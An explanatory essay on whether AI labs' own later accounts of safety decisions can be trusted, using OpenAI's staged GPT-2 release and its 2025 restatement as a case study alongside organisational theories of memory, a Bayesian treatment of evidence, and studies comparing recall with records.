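# How reliable are AI labs' own accounts of their past safety decisions?

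## What a lab's account of a past safety decision claims

An AI lab is a company or research organisation that trains large artificial intelligence models, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Its leaders regularly have to decide how much risk to accept, including when to release a new model, who may use it, which tests it must pass first and what safeguards it needs. Outsiders rarely see these decisions being made. They hear about them afterwards, usually from the lab. Labs also cite past decisions when they argue about how to handle the next model, so it matters whether their accounts are accurate.

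A self-account is an organisation's or its leaders' own later description of what it decided, when and why. Labs give self-accounts in blog posts, in interviews and before legislatures. According to OpenAI's own timeline, for example, the company testified to the US Congress about machine-written text in June 2019, while it was still withholding its largest language model. Self-accounts also accompany two more formal kinds of document, safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, is a lab's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it will do about the results. A system card is the report a lab publishes with a model, describing its tests and safeguards. A framework mostly commits the lab to future actions, but a lab that revises one tends to explain the change, and that explanation is also a self-account.

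OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) opens with a short example of such an account. OpenAI staff using a model built for long-running tasks saw failures that the company's pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. The company concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", its term for releasing systems step by step and learning from how people use them.

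### Event, motive and lesson claims

Those sentences contain three kinds of claim. An event claim is about what the lab did, in this case that OpenAI paused access. A motive claim is about why the lab did it, here because of the failures. A lesson claim is about what the episode shows for policy, here that iterative deployment is valuable. Each claim needs its own evidence, so a reader can accept any one of them and doubt the others.

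Claims about events are the easiest to check, at least when the event was public. A release leaves dated files and announcements, and other people keep copies. A pause in internal access also leaves logs and messages, but only inside the company, so an outsider can check it only if the company shares those records or a court orders it to.

The best evidence for a claim about motive is a document, message or recording made at the time of the decision, before anyone knew the outcome. A public announcement counts, but it is limited because the company chooses which reasons to announce. Minutes, drafts and internal messages are better evidence. So are separate interviews with several participants, if they agree on details that none of them had a reason to coordinate. Even a full archive may not reveal a single motive, because members of a group can agree on an action for different reasons.

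A lesson claim, such as "That caution was unnecessary", is about what would have happened if the lab had acted otherwise, so no archive can settle it. A lab can report its actions and reasons perfectly and still draw a bad lesson from them. Supporting a lesson claim requires evidence about harm, a comparison with cases where someone did act otherwise, and an argument that the next model resembles the last one.

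### The staged release of GPT-2

GPT-2 was a language model, a program that learns to predict the next word of a text. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications* and released a much smaller version that anyone could download. It withheld the full model, the dataset and the training code. Over the following nine months, it released the larger versions in steps.

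| 2019 | Size of the version OpenAI released | OpenAI's position on the larger versions at that date |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 117M parameters (later given as 124M) | Withheld; more public discussion of the strategy in six months |
| May | 345M (later 355M) | Available to selected partners only |
| August | 762M (later 774M) | Full release planned within months, unless partners' findings or misuse changed that |
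| November | 1.5B (1,558M) | None left |

The paired figures describe the same models. OpenAI restated its parameter counts during 2019. In May it still called the February release the 117M version, but it listed that release as 124M in its August timeline.

The dates and sizes are not in dispute, but it is less clear whether OpenAI had planned a sequence of releases from the start. The February announcement contains no such plan. In it, OpenAI called its decision "an experiment" and promised to discuss it again. The phrase "staged release" first appears in the May update to the same post. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) says OpenAI revised its stance in May, while Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, treats the update as a clarification of what had looked like a "partial release". By November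 OpenAI was writing of its "original staged release plan". Later accounts don't separate the February decision from the stages that followed. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the February release as already an attempt "to buy time" for testing and for society to adapt. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), whose author was also lead author on OpenAI's own 2019 report on GPT-2, says OpenAI released four sizes in stages over nine months. The staff may have had stages in mind in February without announcing them. Internal messages from that winter would show whether they did.

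The February text is fairly explicit about motive. OpenAI withheld the model "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology", such as misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts, spam and phishing. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a blog post from the following day, helps to confirm that readers saw this text at the time, because it quotes the key sentence of the release strategy exactly as it now appears on OpenAI's site. OpenAI's second reason in the announcement was to give AI researchers a test case for the norms it expected them to need about what to publish, though it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

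### The 2025 explanation and Brundage's objection

OpenAI discussed GPT-2 again in *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement of principles from March 2025. It wrote that it used to picture artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all cognitive tasks at least as well as a person, as a "discontinuous moment" when systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. If progress works like that, OpenAI argued, the only way to prepare is to practise by treating present systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and it gave GPT-2 as its example. It now expects continuous progress through a series of ever more useful systems, in which case, it wrote, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

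The passage's event claim, that OpenAI initially held the model back, is correct. Its motive claim has two parts. The first is concern about malicious use, the same concern OpenAI cited in 2019. The second is a belief about how AGI would arrive, which is meant to explain why that concern led to so much caution.

Miles Brundage disputed OpenAI's account of the reasoning behind the GPT-2 release. He had worked on the release and later headed policy research at OpenAI, which he left in October 2024. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that Brundage asked on X how much of the decision had depended on thinking of AGI as discontinuous, and answered, "None of it." He said the release was "100% consistent" with the company's current philosophy of iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared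 lessons each time. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

The 2019 posts support Brundage's account on this point. The February announcement doesn't mention AGI. In it, OpenAI did quote its charter's prediction that safety concerns would reduce its publishing, but added that it expected such concerns to "grow over time", which sounds gradual. In August it made the same prediction about the problems of large models. The factors it listed in May for releasing the 345M version were all practical: how easily people could get coherent text out of each size, how soon others would replicate the work, what misuse had turned up, and how much demand there was for good uses. It said it was staging the release so that people could evaluate the effects after each step, which is close to what it now calls iterative deployment.

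OpenAI's version also has some support, because the idea of practising for AGI is well documented. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review in August 2019 that if researchers succeed in building AGI, they will need "a huge amount of historical examples" of how to handle high-stakes work, and that OpenAI was producing some. Shevlane, whose thesis draws on 42 interviews from 2019 to 2021, heard much the same from a senior OpenAI member whom he calls Cameron. Cameron said that withholding GPT-2 was important because of possible misuse, "but also a symbolic thing". Cameron expected progress to get faster and said that if publication norms didn't start to change while the change still looked like a joke, they would not be ready five years later.

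OpenAI's staff did treat GPT-2 partly as a rehearsal, but they could have done so without believing in a sudden leap. Someone who expects fast, continuous progress has just as good a reason to start early, as Cameron argues. The closest thing to evidence of the discontinuous view comes from Hao (2020), who described in *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* how employees voted every year on when AGI would "finally arrive", as if it were an event with a date. This is weak evidence and tells us little about GPT-2. A memo or message from the winter of 2018–19 that tied the release decision to a sudden arrival of AGI would be much stronger evidence, but OpenAI offered none in its 2025 statement.

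Brundage's recollection needs the same scrutiny. He was in a good position to know, having written the February post with six others and been listed first on the May update. But he was also defending his own work, six years later, against a former employer with which he had a grievance. When he left, he said OpenAI had placed growing limits on what he could publish (Fortune, 2024). This doesn't make him wrong, but two of his statements claim more than the record supports. He says "none of it" about the reasoning of everyone involved, though he can vouch only for his own and for what colleagues told him. He also calls the later philosophy "100% consistent" with the earlier release, but in February OpenAI had announced no sequence of releases for it to be consistent with.

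He also wrote that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for its caution, an event claim that old emails could confirm. The public reaction was mixed. In August 2019, MIT Technology Review quoted Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed body to which OpenAI belonged, calling the staged release "a useful experiment". It also quoted Vanya Cohen, a recent graduate who had recreated GPT-2 and argued that withholding the model slowed work on detecting fake text.

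A better check on Brundage's memory is *Dissecting the Controversy around OpenAI's New Language Model* (2019), a panel that the podcast TWIML live-streamed in the month of the release. Brundage and his colleague Amanda Askell gave their reasons there before anyone knew how things would turn out.

### From the history to a rule about proof

OpenAI's motive for holding back GPT-2 bears on how much proof of danger should justify holding a model back. OpenAI's passage can be read as an argument that it was very cautious for so weak a model because it believed AGI would arrive discontinuously, that it has since dropped that belief, and that it therefore no longer has a reason for that sort of caution, so releasing models is normally the safer course. This argument depends mostly on the claim that the belief about AGI caused the caution. If the caution came instead from plain uncertainty about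 misuse, the reason for it still applies after OpenAI's change of mind about AGI, and GPT-2 becomes a precedent for going slowly whenever nobody knows how a new model will be misused.

Brundage thought OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them" and otherwise you keep shipping. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that OpenAI seemed to be offering possible future justifications for actions that might not fit its past safety standards. These are interpretations of a passage, and OpenAI states no such rule. Elsewhere in the same document, OpenAI wrote that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, and that some future models may carry unacceptable risks even relative to their benefits. Brundage also praised most of the document.

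The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz drew the opposite lesson from the same history in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He argued that the fears about GPT-2 look silly only in hindsight. Nobody knew in February 2019 what an open release would do, he wrote, and the point of going step by step was to find out while it was still possible to stop.

The evidence from 2019 doesn't show which of these lessons is right. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but said it could not be aware of every threat. For most of those nine months the public had only the smaller versions, so the lack of evidence could mean either that the model was harmless or that it was dangerous and OpenAI had handled it well. OpenAI's partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. But OpenAI also knew by August of more than five groups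 that had replicated the model, so the delay may have provided less protection than its defenders think.

### Accuracy, completeness and stability

To be reliable, a lab's account of its own decision must be accurate, complete and stable. It is accurate if its statements match records from the time of the decision. It is complete if it leaves out nothing that would change a reader's judgement of the decision. It is stable if it stays the same from one telling to the next, or if the lab explains what new evidence changed it.

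OpenAI's 2025 passage gets the event and the immediate motive right, but no public record from 2019 supports the deeper motive. The bigger problem is that it omits that OpenAI released a small version of the model on the first day and all the larger versions by November. These facts make GPT-2 look much less like the opposite of OpenAI's current policy. The 2019 announcement also left something out. Cameron told Shevlane that a January 2019 Google blog post, which mentioned generating "realistic, long articles", had pushed OpenAI to act, because others were about to start talking about the subject and "we should try and frame this". That reason appears in neither the February post nor Brundage's objection as Nolan reported it. Cameron's account is also a recollection, but it dates from only a year or two after the event and is not especially flattering.

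It is hard to tell whether a lab's account has changed, even over a few days. The GPT-2 passage as Mowshowitz reproduced it differs from the one on OpenAI's site. His version calls the caution "disproportionate" where the site has "outsized", and it says OpenAI "didn't release the model", without the site's "initially". Without that word, the sentence suggests that GPT-2 never came out. He may have worked from a draft, or OpenAI may have edited the page.

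An account that fails one of these tests may contain an error, an omission or a deceit. An error is a false statement that its author believes. An omission leaves out something relevant, whether from ignorance, lack of space or design. A deceit is meant to mislead, by an author who knows the truth. Errors are common and often innocent. In Nolan's own article, for example, OpenAI "eventually" rolls out a partial version of GPT-2, but the small model came out with the announcement. Showing deceit requires evidence of what the writers knew when they wrote. The "we" in the 2025 statement refers to an organisation whose membership had changed. At least three of the seven people who wrote the February 2019 post, Brundage, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, had left by then. Whoever drafted the passage may have been reconstructing a decision made by other people, or may have remembered colleagues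 who really did think in terms of a sudden leap. Drafts of the statement, with staff comments, would help to show which.

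## Why organisations' accounts drift from what happened

Researchers in management, sociology and economics have several theories about why an organisation's explanation of a past decision can be wrong, and most don't require anyone to lie. The theories predict different errors. If people have forgotten things, the gaps in their account should hurt the organisation about as often as they help it. If they remember what they would like to be true, the gaps should favour the organisation. If someone is using the past to persuade, the story should change with the audience.

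### Sensemaking

Sensemaking is how people work out, usually afterwards, a plausible story of what they were doing. The organisational theorist Karl Weick has been developing the idea since the 1960s. *Sensemaking, Organizing, and Surpassing* (Weick, 2020) describes a movement from "flux" to hunches, hunches to words, words to actions, and back to flux. People in a busy situation can't take in everything, so they pick out a few cues and fit them to a pattern they already know, which Holt, in *Sensemaking revisited*, describes as a learnt "frame, narrative or category". Once they have put the story into words, they can share it and act on it, and their actions change the situation they will have to explain next.

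Weick illustrates that last step with a case from intensive care. Doctors who expect an extremely premature baby to die may withdraw life support, and the death then seems to confirm their forecast. Similarly, if a lab's managers decide that their earlier caution was needless, they may test the next model less, find fewer problems and conclude that they were right.

Weick's *Sensemaking in Organizations* (1995) lists seven properties of sensemaking. One is that it is "driven by plausibility rather than accuracy", so a story has to be good enough to act on but not necessarily true. Another is that it looks backwards, so the people telling the story usually know how things turned out, which the people making the decision did not.

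OpenAI's 2025 passage on GPT-2 could have come about in this way. A writer explaining how the company's thinking had changed might pick out the withheld model as the cue, build a before-and-after story around it, and leave out the small model released the same day because it didn't fit. There is no evidence that this happened, but it could have happened without bad faith.

Kaplan and Orlikowski (2013), in *Temporal Work in Strategy Making*, followed five technology projects at a large maker of communications equipment, which they call CommCorp, after the market for optical technology collapsed in 2002. The managers disagreed about the past as well as the future. They could go ahead with a new strategy only when they had an account linking past, present and future that colleagues found coherent, plausible and acceptable. The harder they worked on such accounts, the further the new strategy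 tended to move from the old one.

If that holds elsewhere, a lab that changes course on safety will have a practical need for a new version of its history, and outsiders should be most careful with accounts released alongside a new policy. The finding comes from only one company, though. Kaplan and Orlikowski also note that people can agree on what happened and still dispute what it meant, so the finding applies more to claims about motives and lessons than to claims about events.

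Sensemaking theory is limited as an explanation because almost any story looks like sensemaking once it has been told. It has also included little about power, as Schildt notes. This is a serious gap in a company, because a chief executive's version of a decision is likely to prevail over an engineer's whether or not it is more plausible.

### Forgetting

An organisation's memory is limited to what its people, routines and files preserve. Walsh and Ungson (1991) called these stores "retention bins". Employees pass what they learn to the other bins, such as culture, routines and structure. *On the Forgetting of Corporate Irresponsibility* (Mena, Rintamäki and colleagues, 2016) lists the usual ways the contents get lost: staff leave, archives disappear, knowledge goes out of date, and managers reorganise.

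*Managing organizational forgetting* sorts the losses by whether the organisation meant to forget and whether the knowledge was new or well established. Accidental loss of established knowledge is "memory decay", and accidental loss of new knowledge is "failure to capture". Deliberate loss of established knowledge is "unlearning", and deliberate loss of new knowledge is "avoiding bad habits". Deliberate forgetting can be useful. Mena and colleagues cite a study in which de Holan and Phillips compared hotels in Cuba and found that managers had to drop old routines before better ones could take hold. In *Remembrance of things past?*, de Holan (2004) reached a similar typology from case studies of international alliances.

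This research is mostly about know-how, which is harder to lose than the reason for a decision. A safety test can stay on a lab's checklist for years after the last person who knew why it was there has left. If nobody wrote the reason down, searching the files later won't recover it.

People can also stop sharing a memory they still have. Foroughi and Al-Amoudi (2020), in *Collective forgetting in a changing organization*, studied a British children's charity with about 100 employees. One of the researchers volunteered there, daily for six months and then on and off for another six, and the pair carried out 28 interviews. The charity had reorganised to become more professional and to secure public funding. Nobody intended the changes to alter what staff remembered, but stories that people used to celebrate had almost stopped circulating. Some had become "unusable" because they were about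 work the charity no longer did. Others were "uprooted" because the groups that used to tell them had broken up. Only nine staff had been there more than about five years, and some of them could still tell the old stories to a patient listener. An organisation's official account may therefore leave out things its employees know.

That charity resembles a fast-growing lab in its turnover and changes of purpose, and its forgetting was unplanned. But even unplanned forgetting isn't quite random. Mena and colleagues cite Madsen's research on US coal mining, in which firms remembered the industry's large disasters and soon forgot its smaller accidents. If labs follow the same pattern, they would remember a public scandal long after forgetting a near miss or a two-week pause.

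Companies sometimes try to weaken the memory of something they did wrong, which Mena and colleagues call "forgetting work". A company may play down the harm at first, later silence or win over the people who keep bringing it up, and destroy or distort records and other reminders. In one case they describe, employees kept quiet for nearly forty years about an oil spill in San Luis Obispo, California, partly because they feared punishment and partly because the subject had become taboo. *Forgetting corporate irresponsibility*, a 2024 case study of the Kalamazoo River oil spill, adds that political activity can give a company the power to silence people who remember.

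These cases show that organisations do forgetting work, but not how common it is, because the researchers chose them as examples of it. The intent behind it can also be unclear. After an accounting scandal at the hospital company HealthSouth in 2003, new managers removed the former chief executive's name from the headquarters and the website, and closed the company museum. They may have been hiding the past or repudiating it. Mena and colleagues say that forgetting work need not be coordinated or intentional.

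### Structural secrecy and decoupling

People can also give a wrong account because they never had the facts. In her study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, the sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" for ignorance that arises because specialised units each see only part of what the organisation does. Suppose a lab delays a release. The evaluation team knows that a test gave an ambiguous result, the product team knows that a rival is about to launch, and the finance team knows how much computing power is free. The communications team writes the blog post about the delay from a manager's one-page summary. The post could give the wrong reason even if every team is honest and careful.

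This differs from forgetting because no one ever knew the whole story. The post's writer couldn't recover it by trying harder to remember or by rereading their own notes. An outsider would have to compare several teams' records.

Decoupling is a gap between the procedures an organisation displays and what it does. Mena and colleagues, drawing on the sociologists Meyer and Rowan, describe companies that respond to a scandal with a visible but token change and leave their business practices as they were. After the 2008 financial crisis, many lenders set up ethics training while arguing that high-risk credit was a problem for the whole industry. A decoupled organisation's account can match its paperwork. If a lab's policy requires a risk review before release, its staff may sincerely report that the model was reviewed, even if the reviewers met for ten minutes after the launch date was fixed.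 Checking the account against the published policy would turn up nothing wrong, but the meeting's calendar entry and the messages around it would reveal more.

### Rhetorical history

Organisations also deliberately use their past to persuade people such as staff, investors or governments, a practice Suddaby, Foster and Quinn Trank named "rhetorical history". It needn't involve any false statement. Anteby and Molnár studied an aeronautics firm that, in Mena and colleagues' summary, wilfully left certain events out of its history to preserve its identity.

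Decker, Hassard and Rowlinson (2020), in *Rethinking history and memory in organization studies*, object to how management researchers have taken up the idea. Suddaby and his co-authors drew on historians such as Eric Hobsbawm, who wrote about invented traditions to expose them and complained of people who want "only a past that suits their purpose". Decker and colleagues argue that research on rhetorical history studies stories about the past, using interviews and observation in the present, while historians try to find out what happened from sources that other people can check. Someone who wants to know why a lab made a decision needs the historian's approach. Studying the lab's rhetoric can usefully show what it wants its audience to believe, but not whether its account is true, since persuasive stories sometimes are.

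### Motivated memory

Motivated memory is recall that shifts toward what flatters or serves the person or organisation remembering. The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole argue in *Mindful Economics* (2016) that it exists, even though wrong beliefs lead to bad decisions, because beliefs have value apart from their accuracy. It is pleasant to think well of oneself, confidence helps people persevere, and someone who sincerely believes in their own honesty is better at convincing others of it. People therefore give up some accuracy for comfort, mostly without realising it. They avoid finding things out, discount bad news, and take their own actions as evidence of what they are like.

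An experiment by Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, which Bénabou and Tirole describe, separates the effect of motive from that of confusion. Pairs of people read the same file on a lawsuit over a traffic accident, and the researchers paid them for accurately predicting how the judge had ruled. Predictions differed widely between opponents who learned before reading which side they would represent, and much less between those who learned afterwards. Both groups had the same facts, so having a side while reading must have changed what people took from the file. People who help to launch a model, like the first group, already have a side when they look at the evidence.

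Motives are especially easy to misremember. Bénabou and Tirole point out that people can recall and document what they did more easily than their exact mix of reasons for doing it. In their paper *Identity, Dignity, and Taboos*, people unsure of their deep values infer them from their past choices, and they invest more in that identity when more is at stake. Suppose a lab delayed a model partly over a safety concern and partly because its servers weren't ready. An employee who thinks of the lab as careful remembers the delay correctly, but takes it as proof of care and in time forgets about the servers.

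### How denial spreads through a group

Many people contribute to a lab's account, and their biases can reinforce one another rather than cancel out. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) models when this would happen. In the model, a group works on a joint project and everyone receives the same news about it, good or bad. Each member can accept bad news or treat it as good news, which may take a little mental effort. Each then decides whether to keep working on the project, and meanwhile feels hope or dread about how it will turn out. When the project ends, each person's reward depends partly on their own effort and partly on everyone else's.

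Whether denial spreads depends on whether pressing on after bad news does harm. In a sports team it usually doesn't. Other players' optimism makes a bad situation less bad, so each player can more easily admit the truth. In a bank that is piling up risky loans, colleagues who ignore the warnings make the eventual losses larger, so the truth becomes more frightening and each employee has more reason to deny it. Denial is therefore contagious in groups where it is harmful, which Bénabou calls the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle.

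Let q be the chance of good news, let H and L be the value of effort on the project after good and bad news (L is negative if pressing on does harm), and let 1 − α be the share of each person's result that depends on other people. Facing the facts and denying them can both be stable states of the same group if

(1 − q)(H − L) < (1 − α)(−L)

The right-hand side is each member's loss from other people's denial. The left-hand side is small when bad news is rare. For example, if good news has a 90% chance, H is 1, L is −1, and half of each person's result depends on the others, the left side is 0.2 and the right side is 0.5, so the condition holds. Two identical groups with identical bad news could then settle into opposite states, one facing the facts and the other denying them, if their members care moderately about hope. Members who cared very little would face the facts whatever their colleagues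 did, and those who cared a great deal would always deny them. If only a tenth of each person's result depended on the others, the right side would fall to 0.1 and a group would have just one stable state.

In Bénabou's model, when some members have more influence than others, denial spreads mostly from managers to workers. A worker whose job depends on a manager's judgement has a lot to fear from admitting the manager is wrong, while the manager loses little if the worker is too hopeful. Bénabou concludes that the groups most at risk are those working on new and complex technology that is usually profitable but carries a small chance of disaster, and those whose members can't easily leave. He had banks and companies such as Enron in mind, but an AI lab whose staff hold shares they can't readily sell would fit fairly well. He also shows that, because nobody wants to hear bad news once it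 has arrived, such groups do better if they protect dissenters in advance.

The evidence for the group model is weaker than the evidence for individual bias. Bénabou wrote that no one had yet formally studied motivated thinking across a firm or market, and he relied on case studies and official inquiries. One of his better pieces of evidence is a study by Cheng and colleagues of mid-level managers who packaged mortgages into securities. These managers were more likely than property lawyers or financial analysts in other fields to buy a house at the peak of the US housing bubble, and slower to sell as prices fell. They were risking their own money, so they are unlikely to have privately expected a crash.

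The model is about news of the future, but it extends easily to memories of past safety decisions if staff see the lab's record as a guide to its prospects. An employee who admits that the last AI model was released too early would then have to worry about the next one.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

| Mechanism | Errors to expect in a lab's accounts | Comparison that would reveal them |
|---|---|---|
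| Forgetting | Gaps that favour neither the lab nor its critics, most common for small events and after staff leave | Flattering and unflattering facts from the same period, to see which survive |
| Sensemaking | A story neater than the records and fitted to the known outcome, even when that makes the lab look bad | Accounts from before and after the outcome |
| Structural secrecy | Gaps where one team's knowledge ends and another's begins | Records from several teams |
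| Decoupling | Agreement with written procedure but not with practice | Logs, calendars and messages |
| Motivated memory | Gaps that favour the lab, larger when more is at stake, with the same story told in private | Private statements and early records |
| Rhetorical history | Emphasis and reasons that change with the audience | Statements to staff, investors and legislators from the same month |

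After a disaster, sensemaking and motivated memory should bias accounts in opposite directions. People who know how things ended can easily assemble a neat, plausible story in which the warnings were obvious and managers ignored them, which makes the organisation look worse than it was. Someone protecting the organisation's image would instead remember the warnings as vague.

In other cases, different causes can produce similar errors. Forgetting can look motivated if a lab records its successes more carefully than its failures, because even random losses would then leave a flattering record. An account may differ between audiences for a good reason, such as keeping details of a security weakness from the public. A single error is rarely enough to identify the cause. A company might have left out the small GPT-2 release to persuade readers, or because the writer was in a hurry. Only checking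 a series of accounts against records would show whether the errors tend in one direction.

### How far an account should change an outsider's mind

Suppose that a lab delayed a model and now says it did so for safety. How much more likely does this make it that safety drove the decision? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, gives the answer in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if safety drove the decision ÷ chance of the evidence if it did not)

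The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. The following numbers are illustrative. An outsider starts with even odds, 1 to 1, that safety drove a decision. A lab would give a safety reason in 95% of cases where safety drove the decision, and in 80% of cases where something else did, because safety is a respectable reason and may have played some part. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19. The odds become 1.19 to 1, which is a probability of about 54%. The account barely changes the outsider's estimate because the lab would probably have said the same thing either way. The outsider doesn't have to assume that the lab is lying to reach this result.

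Suppose someone then finds a dated memo, written before the decision, that gives safety as the reason. If such memos exist in 60% of cases where safety drove the decision and 5% of cases where it did not, the likelihood ratio is 12. The odds that safety drove the decision rise to 14.25 to 1, a probability of about 93%. The memo is strong evidence because it would seldom exist if safety hadn't been the reason.

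In Bénabou's model, a person makes the same calculation about their own memory. Someone who remembers good news, and knows that they turn 80% of bad news into good, should multiply the odds that the news was good by 1 ÷ 0.80, or 1.25. If the odds were even to begin with, the probability that the news was good rises from 50% to about 56%. An outsider reading a lab's account is in much the same position as an employee who is trying to remember what happened and knows that their memory favours good news.

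Multiplying the two ratios is correct only if, once the true motive is known, the existence of the memo makes the account no more or less likely. But the person writing the account may have read the memo. If the lab always repeats a safety memo when it has one, the account adds no evidence beyond the memo, and the probability is 12 in 13, or about 92%. This hardly changes the result, because the account was such weak evidence. As long as the 60% and 5% figures are right, no connection between the account and the memo can bring the probability below about 92%.

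The main risk is that the two pieces of evidence are connected, which would make the 5% figure wrong. A lab that plans to cite safety in public might also file a safety memo to support the announcement. Suppose such a memo existed in 40% of cases where the lab falsely cited safety as its reason, and in 60% of cases where the safety account was true. The memo's likelihood ratio would then be only 1.5, and the two pieces of evidence together would give about a 64% probability that the account is true. Dating the memo before the decision doesn't solve this problem if its writers already knew what they would want to say.

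Repetition can mislead in the same way. If five executives each independently gave a safety reason, with the same 95% and 80% chances, the probability would reach about 70%, but it would stay at 54% if all five were repeating a line from the press office.

Selective publication weakens the evidence in a similar way, even when every document is genuine. Suppose that twenty people at the lab each wrote a note before the decision, and that each note independently had a 60% chance of giving safety as the reason if safety drove the decision and a 5% chance if it did not. The lab publishes one note that gives safety as the reason if it can find any. It would almost certainly find one if safety drove the decision, but it would also find one about 64% of the time if safety did not. Together, the lab's account and the published note would leave an outsider only about 65% confident that safety drove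 the decision. An outsider with the whole file could count the notes that mention safety, and would expect about twelve if safety drove the decision and about one if it did not.

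## Experiments and field studies comparing memory with records

Several researchers have asked people about their own past and compared the answers with records from the time. None studied an AI lab, and most looked at individuals' memories of simple facts, such as a ranking or a sum of money. Such facts have a clear right answer, so the researchers could measure how large the errors were and whether they made the person look better.

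### Chief executives and their strategies

Golden (1992), in *The Past Is the Past or Is It*, came closest to testing a company's account of its own past. Chief executives reported their firm's current strategy, and two years later they reported what it had been at the time of the first report. The later answers disagreed with the first ones, which Golden had validated, in 58% of cases. The same executives answered both times, so the disagreement can't have come from staff turnover or from one unit not knowing about another.

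Golden thought the errors were systematic and suggested they might come from faulty memory or from attempts to put past behaviour in a positive light. The errors alone don't show which explanation is right, though an executive who had forgotten would probably welcome a look at the old files, while one who was managing an image might not.

The question may also have caused some of the mismatch. Miller, Cardinal and Glick (1997), in *Retrospective Reports In Organizational Research*, re-examined Golden's study and concluded that things were "not so dire". They argued that researchers can use people's reports about the past if the measure is reliable (it gives the same answer when nothing has changed) and valid (it captures what the researcher wants to measure).

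An unreliable questionnaire could produce mismatches even if executives remembered perfectly. In a hypothetical example, a questionnaire sorts firms into four strategies and classifies each answer correctly 80% of the time, with the errors spread evenly over the other three. Executives with perfect memories would still disagree with their own earlier answers about 35% of the time. If each answer were right only 61% of the time, the disagreement would reach 58%. But Golden had validated the first reports. If those reports were completely accurate, a questionnaire that was right 80% of the time would produce a mismatch of only 20%, and most of the 58% would need another explanation.

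So 58% isn't the rate at which chief executives forget or embellish. To estimate that rate, a researcher could ask the same executives about their current strategy twice within a few weeks. Disagreement between those answers would be mostly measurement error, and any further disagreement after two years would be mostly forgetting or embellishment.

The same problem affects some claims by labs more than others. A lab that says "We took a cautious approach" is putting a messy set of decisions into one category, as Golden's executives had to do, and an honest person might choose a different category on a different day. A claim such as "We released the small model on 14 February" is much less open to this kind of variation. A conflict with the records is therefore better evidence of a faulty account when it concerns a date than when it concerns a description such as "cautious".

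### Store managers and their rankings

Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, avoided most of the measurement problem by asking for a number. They studied a chain of food and beverage stores that ranks its managers every quarter on profits, sales growth, customer service and a senior manager's evaluation. The rank determines each manager's bonus, typically about 22% of base salary for the quarter. Each manager receives the full ranking and discusses the results with a superior.

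In late 2015, the researchers asked 239 managers to recall their rank for the second quarter of that year, which they had learned roughly two months earlier. Anyone who came within ten places would get $1.50. The managers couldn't talk to each other or look the answer up on their phones. The researchers promised not to show individual answers to the company, so the managers had little to gain by boasting. The researchers then checked the answers against the firm's records.

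Of the managers whose memories could be checked, 56% recalled a rank more than ten places better than the true one, and 24% recalled one more than ten places worse. On average, the managers remembered ranking more than 30 places better than they had, among fewer than 300 stores. Recalled and actual rank were still strongly correlated (0.71), and managers who had done badly usually remembered doing somewhat less badly.

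The best managers remembered their performance quite accurately, while those in the middle erred mostly in their own favour. The result also held when the researchers left out the bottom fifth. Carelessness doesn't explain this pattern. If managers had been guessing around the truth, those at the top would have remembered doing worse, because there is nowhere higher to go, and those at the bottom would have remembered doing better. In the middle, errors in each direction would have balanced.

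Managers with flattering memories of their past performance were more likely to be overconfident about their future performance. Before the fourth-quarter results came out, each manager predicted which fifth of the ranking they would land in. Huffman and colleagues compared 77 of these predictions with a statistical model based on each manager's past results, and found that 48% were more optimistic than the model and 21% were less so. When the researchers included both recalled and actual performance in one regression, recalled performance had about twice the effect on the forecast, and the effect of actual performance was no longer statistically significant.

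When a lab's leaders claim lessons from their record on earlier models, they may be relying on the record as they remember it. However, the study doesn't show that flattering memories caused the optimistic forecasts, because a wish to think well of oneself could have caused both.

### Delay, payment and repetition

This kind of bias seems to take time to develop. Huffman and colleagues cite a 2020 laboratory study by Florian Zimmermann in which people received feedback on a test of cognitive ability. They remembered the feedback accurately straight afterwards, but their memories were biased a month later. An interview in the week of a decision is therefore much better evidence than one a year later, even if the same person gives both with equal sincerity.

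Researchers have also found that people sometimes become less overoptimistic when they are paid more for accuracy. Some economists take this as a sign that people had been choosing comfortable beliefs and gave them up when those beliefs would lose them more money. But Conlon (2024), in *Memory Rehearsal and Belief Biases*, points out that people who know their memory is poor may take notes or try harder when more money is at stake, without ever having wanted to believe anything false. So if a lab's account becomes more accurate after a court or a journalist starts asking questions, that doesn't prove the first version was dishonest.

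Conlon's own experiment examined what happens when people keep discussing some experiences and not others. Participants listed classes they had done well or badly in at school or college, then discussed three of them with a large language model. Conlon randomly chose whether these would be three successes or three failures, and told participants how the topics had been selected. A week later, participants recalled 72.1% of the classes they had discussed and 45.9% of the others.

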